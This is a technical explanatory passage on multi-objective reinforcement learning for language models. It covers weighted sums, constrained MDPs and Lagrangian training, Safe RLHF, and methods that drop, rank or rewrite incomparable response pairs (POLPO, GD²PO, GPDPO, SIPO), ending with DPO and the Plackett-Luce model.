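Even where weights can reach every compromise, evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced compromises. Das and Dennis trace this to the slope of the front, because the weighted sum is highest where the slope matches the ratio of the weights. Suppose a summary with completeness $x$ has brevity $1 - x^2$, and the weights are $w$ on completeness and $1 - w$ on brevity. The best $x$ is then $w/(2(1-w))$, or 1 if that is smaller. Trying eleven values of $w$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, gives $x$ values of 0, 0.06, 0.13, 0.21, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.75, and then 1 four times. Only one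 of the eleven trials lands between 0.5 and 1, and for a language model each trial may be a full training run.

Other formulas can select compromises that a weighted sum cannot. *Tchebycheff scalarisation* multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best achievable value by a weight and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both extremes and 0.3 for the paragraph, so the formula picks the paragraph. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that varying the weights in this formula can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies may randomise.

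### Randomising between the extremes

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the one-paragraph summary is not a good compromise. A system that flips a coin between the full summary and the one-line summary averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both scores than the paragraph's (0.4, 0.4).

For any two policies, a system that follows one with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$ has average scores on the straight line between theirs. The averages that randomised policies can achieve therefore form a *convex* set, which has no hollows. Qiu and colleagues proved that in a finite Markov decision process with episodes of fixed length, this set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. As a result, every Pareto-optimal randomised policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal ones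 may maximise none. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with $K$ objectives, the best policy is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic ones, for any way of combining the objectives that always counts an improvement on one of them as better.

The flat faces cause a different problem. With equal weights, the full summary, the one-line summary and every mixture of the two score 0.5, so the weights don't determine which of them the system learns. With any other weights, either the full summary or the one-line summary scores highest. A designer who wants the half-and-half mixture therefore can't rely on weights to produce it, even though it maximises the equally weighted sum.

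Randomising works well if only averages matter. A delivery company that cares about its total fuel use and driving time over a year can alternate between fast routes and economical ones. But randomising doesn't help if every episode must be acceptable. Half the readers of the coin-flipping system get a summary that is too long to read, the other half get one that is too short to use, and no reader gets a summary that scores (0.5, 0.5). For such readers, a designer can apply a non-linear rule, such as the minimum, to each summary's scores before averaging. The minimum gives the three summaries 0, 0 and 0.4.

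People may also object to leaving decisions to chance. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, mentions websites and self-driving cars as cases where randomising raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Controlling the pseudorandom numbers would make the decisions reproducible but no easier to justify.

### Limits instead of weights

A designer can also avoid weights by maximising one reward and setting limits on everything else. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gives a unified theory of this approach. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ for its expected total cost of type $k$, and $d_k$ for the limit on that cost. The problem is

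$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \text{ for every } k.$$

If the cost is 1 for a response that fails a constraint and 0 for one that meets it, the limit is the highest acceptable failure rate.

For the summaries, the designer might ask for the most complete option with a brevity of at least 0.4. If the system has to use the same option every time, it should write the paragraph. If it may randomise, it does better by writing the full summary 60% of the time and the one-line summary 40% of the time, which averages 0.6 for completeness and 0.4 for brevity. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) note in *Position* that limits like this can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, including those that a weighted sum misses.

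For a small, fully known environment, Altman's theory reduces the problem to a linear program, which standard software can solve. The variables are the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state, and the expected reward and costs are weighted sums of these frequencies. The problem is much harder if the policy must be deterministic. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases.

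The blog post also has a two-action example that shows why a fixed penalty can't replace a limit. In an equivalent version, an agent chooses between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1. The expected cost must not exceed 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$, so the best policy is $p = 0.5$.

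Now drop the limit and charge a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The policy is then worth $p(1-\lambda)$:

| Penalty | Best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always risky | Breaks the limit |
| Exactly 1 | Every policy ties | Anything from always safe to always risky |
| Above 1 | Always safe | Earns no reward |

A penalty of 1 correctly weighs cost against reward at the optimum, but a learner facing that penalty has no reason to choose half and half over anything else. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives the more general result that no stationary reward function can express the class of problems that includes constrained ones.

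### Adjusting the penalty during training

*Lagrangian training* keeps the penalty but lets it change. The penalty is now called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and each limit has its own. With one limit $d$, training repeats these steps:

1. The current policy produces a batch of responses.
2. The algorithm measures their average cost $\hat J_C$.
3. It raises the multiplier if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, but never to less than zero: $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d))$.
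4. It updates the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 10% and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. A batch with 30% failures raises the multiplier by 0.1, and a batch with 4% failures lowers it by 0.03. If $\eta$ is zero, the method is an ordinary fixed penalty.

A step size is usually easier to choose than a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes. None of the penalties produced an average close to 70%, but 15 of the step sizes did. At the 70% limit, the Lagrangian classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the limit. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but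 each attempt requires a training run, and the search in another of their examples took seven.

The multiplier can also make training oscillate. In the two-action example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0. The risky action is the better choice, so $p$ rises towards 1, and $\lambda$ climbs while $p$ is above 0.5. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the safe action becomes the better choice and $p$ falls. But when $p$ gets back to 0.5, $\lambda$ is still above 1, so $p$ keeps falling. It rises again only once $\lambda$ drops below 1, and then it overshoots in the other direction. This happens because the multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late. In the blog post's simulations, the swings died out slowly when the multiplier moved faster than the policy, but the policy kept swinging between its two extremes when it was the faster of the two.

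These swings matter more for safety than for most other goals, because a model may violate its limit badly for part of every cycle. A common remedy, PI control, sets the multiplier using the current violation as well as the accumulated ones, so the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the policy improves. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) connects this to an older method that adds a curved penalty to the objective. PI control can also find solutions that lie in a hollow. Ramirez and colleagues minimised $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with a limit on $\sin x$. Every fixed penalty leads to one end of the range or the other, and plain Lagrangian updates don't converge. With enough damping, PI control found the right answer for all eight limits they tried. The averages a neural network can achieve may still have hollows, because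 the convexity theorem covers the set of all randomised policies and a given network can represent only some of them.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that Lagrangian methods guarantee a good result only on average. A policy that swings between always safe and always risky may meet the limit on average over the whole run, but the developer releases one model, and averaging the parameters of large models isn't feasible. The method it proposes uses a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit. In the two-action example the objective becomes

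$$p - \lambda \max(0,\ p - 0.5).$$

For any $\lambda$ above 1, this is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the designer no longer has to find the one right value of $\lambda$. This works because the penalty depends on the policy's average cost. A scalar reward that scores each response separately can't apply such a penalty, because whether one more risky response should be penalized depends on how many others the policy produces.

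### Constrained training of language models

In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues applied this approach to language models in Safe RLHF. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's preferences. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that Safe RLHF also learns a separate cost model, because helpfulness and safety can conflict. It trains the policy to be as helpful as possible under an explicit constraint that keeps the expected harmfulness cost below a threshold.

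Later work extended the idea. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* moves the trade-off from training to when the model writes its answer. It shows that solving the Safe RLHF problem reduces to finding a single number that sets the weight of safety in the score guiding the model's writing. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, aligns language models by maximising a primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

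Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined Lagrangian training with GRPO. They found that if the algorithm subtracts the weighted costs from the reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the reward and of every other cost. To avoid this, their method normalises the reward and each cost separately, as GDPO does, and then applies the multipliers. The resulting updates no longer follow the original Lagrangian objective exactly, so the theory of constrained optimisation is only a guide to the outcome of training.

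They first tested this in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal but could step on lava or run its battery low at most 1% of the time. When they combined the rewards before normalising, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised first, training was more stable and the rates rose towards the 1% limit.

The language-model experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was for short answers, and the limits concerned correctness, format and whole-number answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and then the average length in tokens. PPO-Lagrangian is Lagrangian training with PPO instead of GRPO.

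| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Constrained GRPO, combining first | Constrained GRPO, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 62.9 / 297 | 60.4 / 347 | 64.0 / 247 | 71.2 / 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0 / 330 | 64.2 / 753 | 75.1 / 335 | 80.2 / 350 |
| 7 billion | 76.8 / 127 | 89.1 / 328 | 73.1 / 120 | 88.7 / 257 |

Under GDPO, the largest model was no more accurate than the middle one, apparently because it had learned to write very short answers. Keeping correctness as a constraint prevented this, but only when the rewards were normalised before they were combined. At the two larger sizes, constrained GRPO that combined the rewards first did worse than GDPO. A heavier weight on correctness might also have helped GDPO, so the comparison doesn't rule out that some fixed weights would have worked.

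The same team also trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan routes for a car. A scene's score on the driving benchmark is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. Constrained training used this weighted average as the reward and limited each of the first three kinds of failure to 1%.

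| Training | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| GRPO with the benchmark's own score as reward | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| GRPO with the best fixed weights tried | 62.3 | 38.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 73.7 | 53.6 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Training directly on the score made the model worse at it, probably because the veto left too little signal to learn from. The constrained methods did much better, though with slower progress along the route, but they still didn't meet the limits. On real test scenes, the model trained with constrained GRPO avoided causing a collision 95.7% of the time, stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time and kept to the right direction 98.9% of the time, against a target of 99% for each. On the synthetic scenes, all three figures were at or below 90%. Including a limit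 in the training problem therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will meet it, and someone still has to check.

### Who sets the limits, and what they permit

Ramirez and colleagues' strongest argument for limits is accountability. Outsiders can check whether a finished model meets a limit such as "at most 1% of answers are unsafe", and they can object to the limit itself. Anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number, whereas lowering a penalty from 0.8 to 0.6 may relax the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. This advantage depends on the developer publishing the limit and on outsiders understanding the quantity being limited, which is easier for a failure rate than for the output of a learned cost model.

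None of this settles who should choose the number. Laws, customers or safety teams may supply it, but in the experiments above the researchers chose it themselves. For safety in language, even defining a violation is difficult because it depends on context. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore learns the constraints from data. The designer doesn't have to write them down, but whoever selected and labelled the data makes much of the decision, and the learned constraints are harder to inspect than a written rule.

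A limit also implies that the designer gains nothing from doing better than required. The grid-world agent let its failure rates rise to the limit because further caution earned no reward. If fewer violations are always better, a penalty describes the designer's preferences more accurately than a limit does. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold.

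The most serious weakness is that a limit on an average permits individual violations, and these can be concentrated in one kind of case. If one prompt in ten is dangerous, a limit of 1% over all prompts lets the model give a harmful answer to a tenth of the dangerous ones. Adding harmless prompts to the training data would let it fail on more of the dangerous ones without exceeding the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with the same structure. An agent earns one safety point if it starts on the right. If it starts on the left, it can make a move that earns reward but loses a safety point. The average number of safety points must not be negative. If every episode starts on the left, the agent can never make that move. If a quarter of episodes start on the right, the best policy makes the move in a third of the episodes that start on the left.

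*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces the limit on the average with a separate limit and multiplier for each training example. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, instead of reinforcement learning. In its safety task, the model's probability of refusing must be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless prompt, so extra caution on one prompt can't make up for a lapse on another. Because a few examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, the method can loosen individual limits, with a penalty that rises with the square of the violation. On three tasks with small language models, it reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance.

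Such limits still apply only to the training examples, and they constrain probabilities. A model that refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.95 meets a threshold of 0.9 but complies one time in twenty. A designer who can't accept that has to enforce the requirement on each output, for instance by building the model so that it can't produce a forbidden one. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this wherever the structure of the problem allows it. It is practical for a format rule that a program can check, but much less so for harmfulness.

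## What is lost when incomparable pairs are discarded

Weights and limits both help a learner choose between two responses that each pass a check the other fails. A designer who supplies neither still has to decide how to handle such a pair. The table applies the four options to programs A and B from the opening example, whose test results were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Treatment | Training target | Assumption behind it |
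|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | None | None about how A compares with B |
| Call it a tie | A and B should score the same | The first two tests together are worth exactly as much as the third |
| Force an order by a score | A should score higher, because it passes more tests | Two passes outweigh one, whichever tests they are |
| Change the task | One response should score higher on a new task where it clearly wins | Learning the new task helps with the old one |

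Dropping a pair can have a very different effect from calling it a tie. Program C, with results (1, 0, 0), is worse than A and incomparable with B. As explained earlier, calling B tied with both A and C would erase A's lead over C. If the designer drops both pairs instead, A can stay above C, and B can have any score. Yamashita and colleagues leave pairs unordered by dropping them.

A learner that fits ties approximately loses less. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to three labels: A beats C, A and B split evenly, and B and C split evenly. The closest fit gives A an 82% chance of beating C. Without the two ties, the fitted chance approaches 100%.

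### How often two responses conflict

The number of checks determines how much there is to drop. Suppose every response passes each of $n$ checks with even odds, independently of the other checks. On a single check, two responses have four equally likely combinations of results, and in three of them the first response does at least as well as the second. The first response therefore does at least as well on every check with probability $(3/4)^n$, and so does the second. Both are true at once only if the results are identical, which has probability $(1/2)^n$. Every other pair is incomparable, so

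$$\Pr(\text{incomparable}) = 1 - 2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

For a pass probability $p$ other than one half, 3/4 becomes $1-p(1-p)$ and 1/2 becomes $1-2p(1-p)$. The last column of the table uses $p = 0.9$.

| Checks | Identical results | One dominates | Incomparable | Incomparable if 90% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 59.4% | 28.1% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 41.2% | 55.7% | 12.3% |
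| 10 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 88.8% | 35.9% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 71.6% |

If each of 20 checks passed or failed independently with equal probability, dropping incomparable pairs would discard almost every pair of responses. Real checks rarely behave this way. If every program that passes a hard test also passes all the easier ones, no two programs are incomparable, however many tests there are. A model may also get the same result on a given check nearly every time it answers a given prompt, so its responses hardly differ in which checks they pass.

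Yamashita and colleagues measured this on three instruction-following datasets, using groups of responses that a model produced before they began training it. Prompts in IFM5 have one to five constraints, and those in MulDimIF have up to eight. MathIF combines a mathematics problem with up to three constraints, and a correct answer counts as another check. The table gives the percentage of groups of each kind.

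| Dataset | Responses per group | All results identical | All differing responses ranked | Some ranked, some incomparable | Results differ, none ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5 | 16 | 52.1 | 38.8 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| MulDimIF | 16 | 25.1 | 43.5 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| MathIF | 8 | 23.5 | 45.9 | 29.3 | 1.3 |

These percentages are shares of groups, while the formula gives a share of pairs. A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs, and a single incomparable pair puts the group in one of the last two columns. Only groups in those two columns contain incomparable pairs, so at most 9.1% of the pairs in IFM5 can be incomparable. With even odds, the formula predicts about 22% when averaged over that dataset's mix of one to five constraints.

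On two sets of programming problems, APPS and AceCode, 14% to 23% of groups contained both ranked and incomparable programs. On the three-test Python problems that the opening example came from, at most about 7% did.

Dropping incomparable pairs seldom leaves a whole group without a training signal. In the instruction-following data, groups whose results differed but included no dominance pair made up at most 1.3% of all groups, before or after training. Before training, the share of groups with at least one dominance pair was within 0.3 percentage points of the share with at least two different pass rates, so a learner using only dominance would have had a signal almost as often as one using the pass-rate reward.

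Discarding incomparable pairs can remove more of the training signal as training proceeds. In the run that used POLPO, Yamashita and colleagues' method of training on dominance alone, the share of APPS groups with a dominance pair fell from about 76% to 54%. In the pass-rate run, the share of groups whose responses had different pass rates stayed at about 70% or higher. Each figure comes from a different trained model, so part of the gap may reflect different responses rather than dropped pairs. The IFM5 results also suggest another reason that groups provide no training signal. After POLPO training, 43.5% of groups still contained a failure. In about two-thirds of those groups, all 16 responses failed exactly the same checks, and in only 3% the responses had different results but none dominated another.

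### What clear wins leave undetermined

Every weighted sum with positive weights ranks the dominant response higher, so even a million dominance pairs are equally consistent with weights of 1, 1 and 3 on the three tests and weights of 2, 1 and 1. If somebody fits weights to such pairs, with a penalty on large weights to keep them finite, the largest weight tends to go to the test on which the responses differ most often, even if the designer barely cares about that test.

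A single judgement about an incomparable pair would narrow down the weights much more. Suppose the three weights add up to 1 and every combination is equally plausible beforehand. If the designer prefers B to A, the third test must weigh more than the first two together, which rules out three-quarters of the combinations. If the designer prefers A, that rules out the other quarter.

If programs A and B each pass a test that the other fails, the test results don't show which program is better overall. Discarding the pair therefore loses no information about the designer's priorities, unless someone has stated which program is better overall. When a person chooses between a helpful answer and a harmless one, the choice shows how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and discarding it loses that information.

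Dropping the pair of A and B loses the fact that B passes the third test. If the group contains only A, B and C, both of B's pairs are dropped, and B has no effect on the update even though it is the only program that passes this test. If the group also contains a program that crashes, with results (0, 0, 0), B dominates that program and earns some credit. How much information is lost by dropping a pair therefore depends on which other responses the model produced.

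### Dropping whole responses

Some methods discard whole responses, not just incomparable pairs. GD²PO, a variant of GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, as GDPO does. It then drops every response that is above average on one reward and below average on another, and shrinks the group's remaining update in proportion to the share of responses dropped.

This filter would remove all three programs. Program A is above average on the first two tests and below average on the third, B shows the reverse pattern, and C is above average only on the first. The group would then produce no update, although A dominates C.

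*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many responses GD²PO's filter discarded when Qwen3-1.7B was trained to call external tools, with four responses sampled per prompt. One run rewarded correctness and longer reasoning (up to 512 words), and a second also rewarded correct format. Over 200 steps, the filter discarded 35,937 responses in the first run and 58,689 in the second, roughly 9% and 14% of those sampled.

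| Discarded responses | Two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference tool calls exactly | 23.2% | 27.3% |
| Had a clear comparison with at least one other response | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| Of all discarded: only better than others | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Of all discarded: better than some, worse than others | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| Of all discarded: only worse than others | 43.8% | 44.0% |

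The filter could discard a correct response just because its reasoning was shorter than the group's average. Its decision also depended on which other responses were in the group. When Xu and colleagues kept a response fixed and enlarged its group from 4 to 64, the filter's decision changed in 16% of cases with two rewards and 27% with three. Whether one response dominates another depends only on those two, so enlarging the group doesn't change it.

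GPDPO keeps GD²PO's filter but adds a second term to the training objective. For every dominance pair that includes at least one discarded response, this term raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. If the filter discarded only one of the two, the term changes only that response's probability and uses the other as a fixed reference. For the three programs, the term would recover the comparison between A and C.

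The method was more accurate than GD²PO on API-Bank, a test of tool use, for both model sizes and both sets of rewards. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points, with the largest from 62.5% to 65.0%. These were single runs on 597 questions, so the gains amount to 5 to 15 questions.

Many of the recovered comparisons were also less informative than the 88% figure suggests. In the two-reward run with GD²PO, 56% of the dominance pairs that involved a discarded response were tied on correctness and differed only in reasoning length. These pairs are free of conflict, but they only teach the model to reason for longer.

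### Training only where the objectives agree

In human preference data with several objectives, each objective has its own label for which of two responses is better. Agnihotri tested the effect of keeping only the pairs on which the labels agree, using an artificial task where inputs and outputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and two known functions give the rewards. In one version, the first reward is highest at an output of 0.25 and the second at 0, so every output in between is a different compromise. A policy trained with DPO on the agreeing pairs missed large portions of the Pareto front.

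Agnihotri's explanation is that the filter removes exactly the pairs that show a trade-off. When both outputs are between 0 and 0.25, the first reward always favours the larger one and the second the smaller one, so the filter would discard every such pair if the labels had no noise.

The labels in this task are noisy, however, and that causes a less obvious problem. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the amounts by which output $y$ beats output $y'$ on the two rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first label favours $y$ with odds of $e^{\Delta_1}$ and the second with odds of $e^{\Delta_2}$. If the labels are independent, then among the pairs on which they agree

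$$\frac{\Pr(\text{both favour } y)}{\Pr(\text{both favour } y')} = e^{\Delta_1} \cdot e^{\Delta_2} = e^{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}.$$

These are the odds a single label would have if it came from the plain sum of the two rewards. Dropping the conflicts therefore gives the rewards equal weights here, although nobody chose them. In Agnihotri's task, that sum is highest at an output of about 0.15.

This helps explain why training on labels from one weighted sum also missed much of the front. Training on either dataset gives one compromise for each input, whereas the constrained method that came close to the front can produce others when the designer changes the limit. Any method that fixes the trade-off once would therefore have part of this gap.

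With real language models, training only on pairs where the objectives agree on the better response did poorly, but not always worst. For Zephyr-7b-beta, it gave normalised rewards of 0.34 for helpfulness and 0.38 for harmlessness, compared with 0.53 and 0.51 for Agnihotri's constrained method. In a test with humour as a third objective, it gave higher rewards on all three than MODPO, a version of DPO that combines the objectives using weights.

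The share of data the filter removes varies widely between datasets. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted conflicting pairs in two of them. In HelpSteer, three objectives disagreed on 11.9% of pairs and five disagreed on 17.9%. In BeaverTails, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the two objectives disagreed on 53.8%. If every label were a coin flip, two objectives would disagree on 50% of pairs and five on 94%. The HelpSteer objectives therefore mostly agree, while those in BeaverTails conflict slightly more often than chance.

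Li and colleagues then trained models on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs were conflicting. They used two methods, MODPO and DPO soups. DPO soups trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters. With more conflicts, results got worse on every objective, and at 90%, DPO soups was barely better than no preference training. But models trained with fewer conflicts were harder to steer, because changing the objectives' weights moved them over a narrower range of compromises. The subsets were the same size, so the experiment did not measure the effect of having less data. Discarding the conflicting pairs in BeaverTails would remove more than half of its pairs.

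Keeping a conflicting pair still requires choosing whether to treat it as a tie or to rank one response above the other. In the simplest weighted version of DPO, with weight $w$ on the objective that favours the first response and $1-w$ on the other, the loss for that pair is lowest when the model favours the first response with probability $w$. Equal weights therefore make the pair a tie, while unequal weights create a soft preference for the response favoured by the objective with more weight.

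### Finding a response that beats both

Li and colleagues' own method, SIPO, replaces the conflicting pair with two pairs that have a clear winner. If response $a$ is more helpful and response $b$ is more harmless, it looks for a response $c$ that is better than both on both counts:

1. It trains one model for each objective.
2. It combines these models' predictions under several different weights to write new responses.
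3. The combined models review each response for flaws and revise it.
4. It keeps a response only if all the models' own reward estimates place it above both $a$ and $b$.
5. It trains the models to prefer $c$ to $a$ and $c$ to $b$.

On both datasets, SIPO gave better compromises than the methods Li and colleagues compared it with. On BeaverTails, the average gains were 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, on the scales of the reward models that scored the results. SIPO brought no improvement when Li and colleagues replaced the conflicting pairs with ones on which the objectives already agreed, so the benefit seems to come from resolving conflicts and not just from extra training on text the model wrote itself.

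Separate reward models scored the new HelpSteer responses higher on average on both objectives. On BeaverTails, the new responses were much more harmless than the originals, but their average helpfulness was 0.4 lower than that of the originals labelled more helpful. So the filter, which relied on the model's own estimates, accepted at least some responses that were not better on both objectives. This may be hard to avoid when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because there may be no response that beats both originals on both objectives.

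If the search succeeds, the model learns to do better than either $a$ or $b$. This makes the trade-off between them less urgent, but the two remain unranked.

### Rewriting the request

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps both responses in an incomparable pair and changes the instruction. Suppose a prompt asks for fewer than 200 words and a certain keyword. One reply has the keyword but is 250 words long, and the other is 150 words long but lacks the keyword. Neither dominates, but if the prompt had asked for at least 200 words and the keyword, the first reply would have met both constraints and the second neither.

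The method reverses every constraint that the preferred response failed, so that this response satisfies the whole of the new instruction. It can also reverse the constraints that the second response failed, asking for fewer than 200 words and no keyword, so that the second response wins. Each conflicting pair yields two training examples, and in each the winner leads by the number of constraints on which the responses differ.

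Huang and colleagues were mainly concerned about pairs that earlier methods ranked by the number of constraints met. Suppose one response meets constraints 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another meets 4, 5 and 6. Ranking by count puts the first response higher, but the model may then learn not to meet constraints 5 and 6. If those two constraints were reversed, so that violating them counted as meeting them, the first response would meet all six and the second only one, and the first response's lead would grow from one constraint to five.

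Incomparable pairs were common. Huang and colleagues sampled five responses for each of 5,000 queries. For 77% of the queries, they could pair two responses that met different numbers of constraints, but only 63% had a pair in which one response met more constraints and did no worse on any constraint.

Reversing raised Llama-3.1 8B's average score by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 points on Multi-IF compared with ordinary DPO. Both benchmarks test instructions that span several turns of conversation. When each method used 5,000 pairs, the model fully met 70.9% of SysBench instructions with reversing and 66.7% with DPO, so more training data doesn't explain the gain.

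The method depends on finding a true opposite. Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversed constraints by hand and found 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable and 8.4% unacceptable. The other 2.4%, such as a statement that the audience is high-school girls, had no opposite. One bad reversal changed "must end with an exclamation mark" to "must end with a period", but a reply ending in a question mark fails both. If errors are independent, the chance that all three reversals in a three-constraint instruction are acceptable is only about 71%.

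Reversing constraints also suits some tasks much better than others. A user might reasonably ask for a longer answer instead of a shorter one, but would not ask for a function that gives the wrong answer for 73. In the two-reply example, no training pair includes a reply that is short and contains the keyword, so the model has to work out from the two rewritten prompts how to satisfy the original one.

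### Why a forced order can be worse than none

Discarding an incomparable pair can lose a comparison that was probably right. If every combination of weights is equally plausible, ranking A above B by pass rate is correct under three-quarters of them.

The errors don't average out. Ranking by pass rate always favours the response with more passes, so a check that few responses pass is repeatedly outweighed by the others. In the FizzBuzz experiment, this happened to the test for 33. A program that handles 33 correctly but fails two other inputs ranks below one that fails only on 33, so the update can make correct handling of 33 even rarer. After the same number of sampled programs, the policy trained with the pass-rate reward almost never passed that test, while the policy trained on dominance alone passed it with probability 99.28%.

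Xu and colleagues' experiments also give some support to discarding. GD²PO, which discards conflicting responses, was more accurate than GDPO, which keeps them, in three of four comparisons. In another test, replacing GPDPO's dominance pairs with an order based on the summed reward lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8%, slightly below GD²PO's 62.5%. That gap with GD²PO is only four questions, so ordering by summed reward was not clearly worse than discarding, but there was no sign that the extra comparisons helped.

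Discarding incomparable pairs makes the most sense when the model can keep producing new responses and a program can check them easily. Little is lost by dropping a pair then, because a later group may contain a response that clearly wins, whereas ranking the pair wrongly trains the model away from something the designer wanted. With a fixed set of human judgements, there may be no later group. If the objectives also conflict in half of the pairs, as in BeaverTails, discarding that half may remove the only evidence of which compromise people would accept.

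## Learning only from comparisons that one response clearly wins

Discarding incomparable pairs leaves a list of clear wins, and the learner still needs a rule for turning that list into an update. Yamashita and colleagues propose Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO). For each prompt it takes these steps:

1. The current policy writes a group of responses, eight or 16 in their language-model experiments.
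2. The checks run on each response, and the algorithm lists every pair in which one response dominates the other.
3. Each response gets a score that measures how much more likely it is now than under a fixed reference model, usually the model before training.
4. The scores define a probability for every possible ranking of the group from best to worst.
5. The algorithm changes the model to raise the total probability of the rankings that agree with every pair on the list.

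A response that passes every check dominates every response that doesn't, so complete success always counts as a win. Unlike all-pass training, POLPO can also learn from a group in which no response passes every check, as long as one response dominates another.

### Using the model as its own reward

The scores in step 3 come from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). RLHF first fits a reward model to people's choices between responses, then trains the policy to maximise that reward, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the penalty is

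$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. A policy $\pi_\theta$ therefore needs no separate reward model. Its own scores,

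$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

give the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ as $\sigma(s(y_w) - s(y_l))$. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Reducing it raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the update is larger when the scores put the pair in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues trained on a fixed set of human choices. POLPO uses the same scores, but the model writes new responses throughout training and the checks determine which ones win.

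### Probabilities for whole rankings

The *Plackett-Luce model* in step 4 extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It fills the places one at a time. Give each response a weight $w_i = e^{s_i}$. A response takes first place with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, the remaining responses compete for second place in the same way, and so on. The probability that three responses finish in the order A, B, C is

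$$\Pr(A, B, C) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + w_C} \times \frac{w_B}{w_B + w_C}.$$

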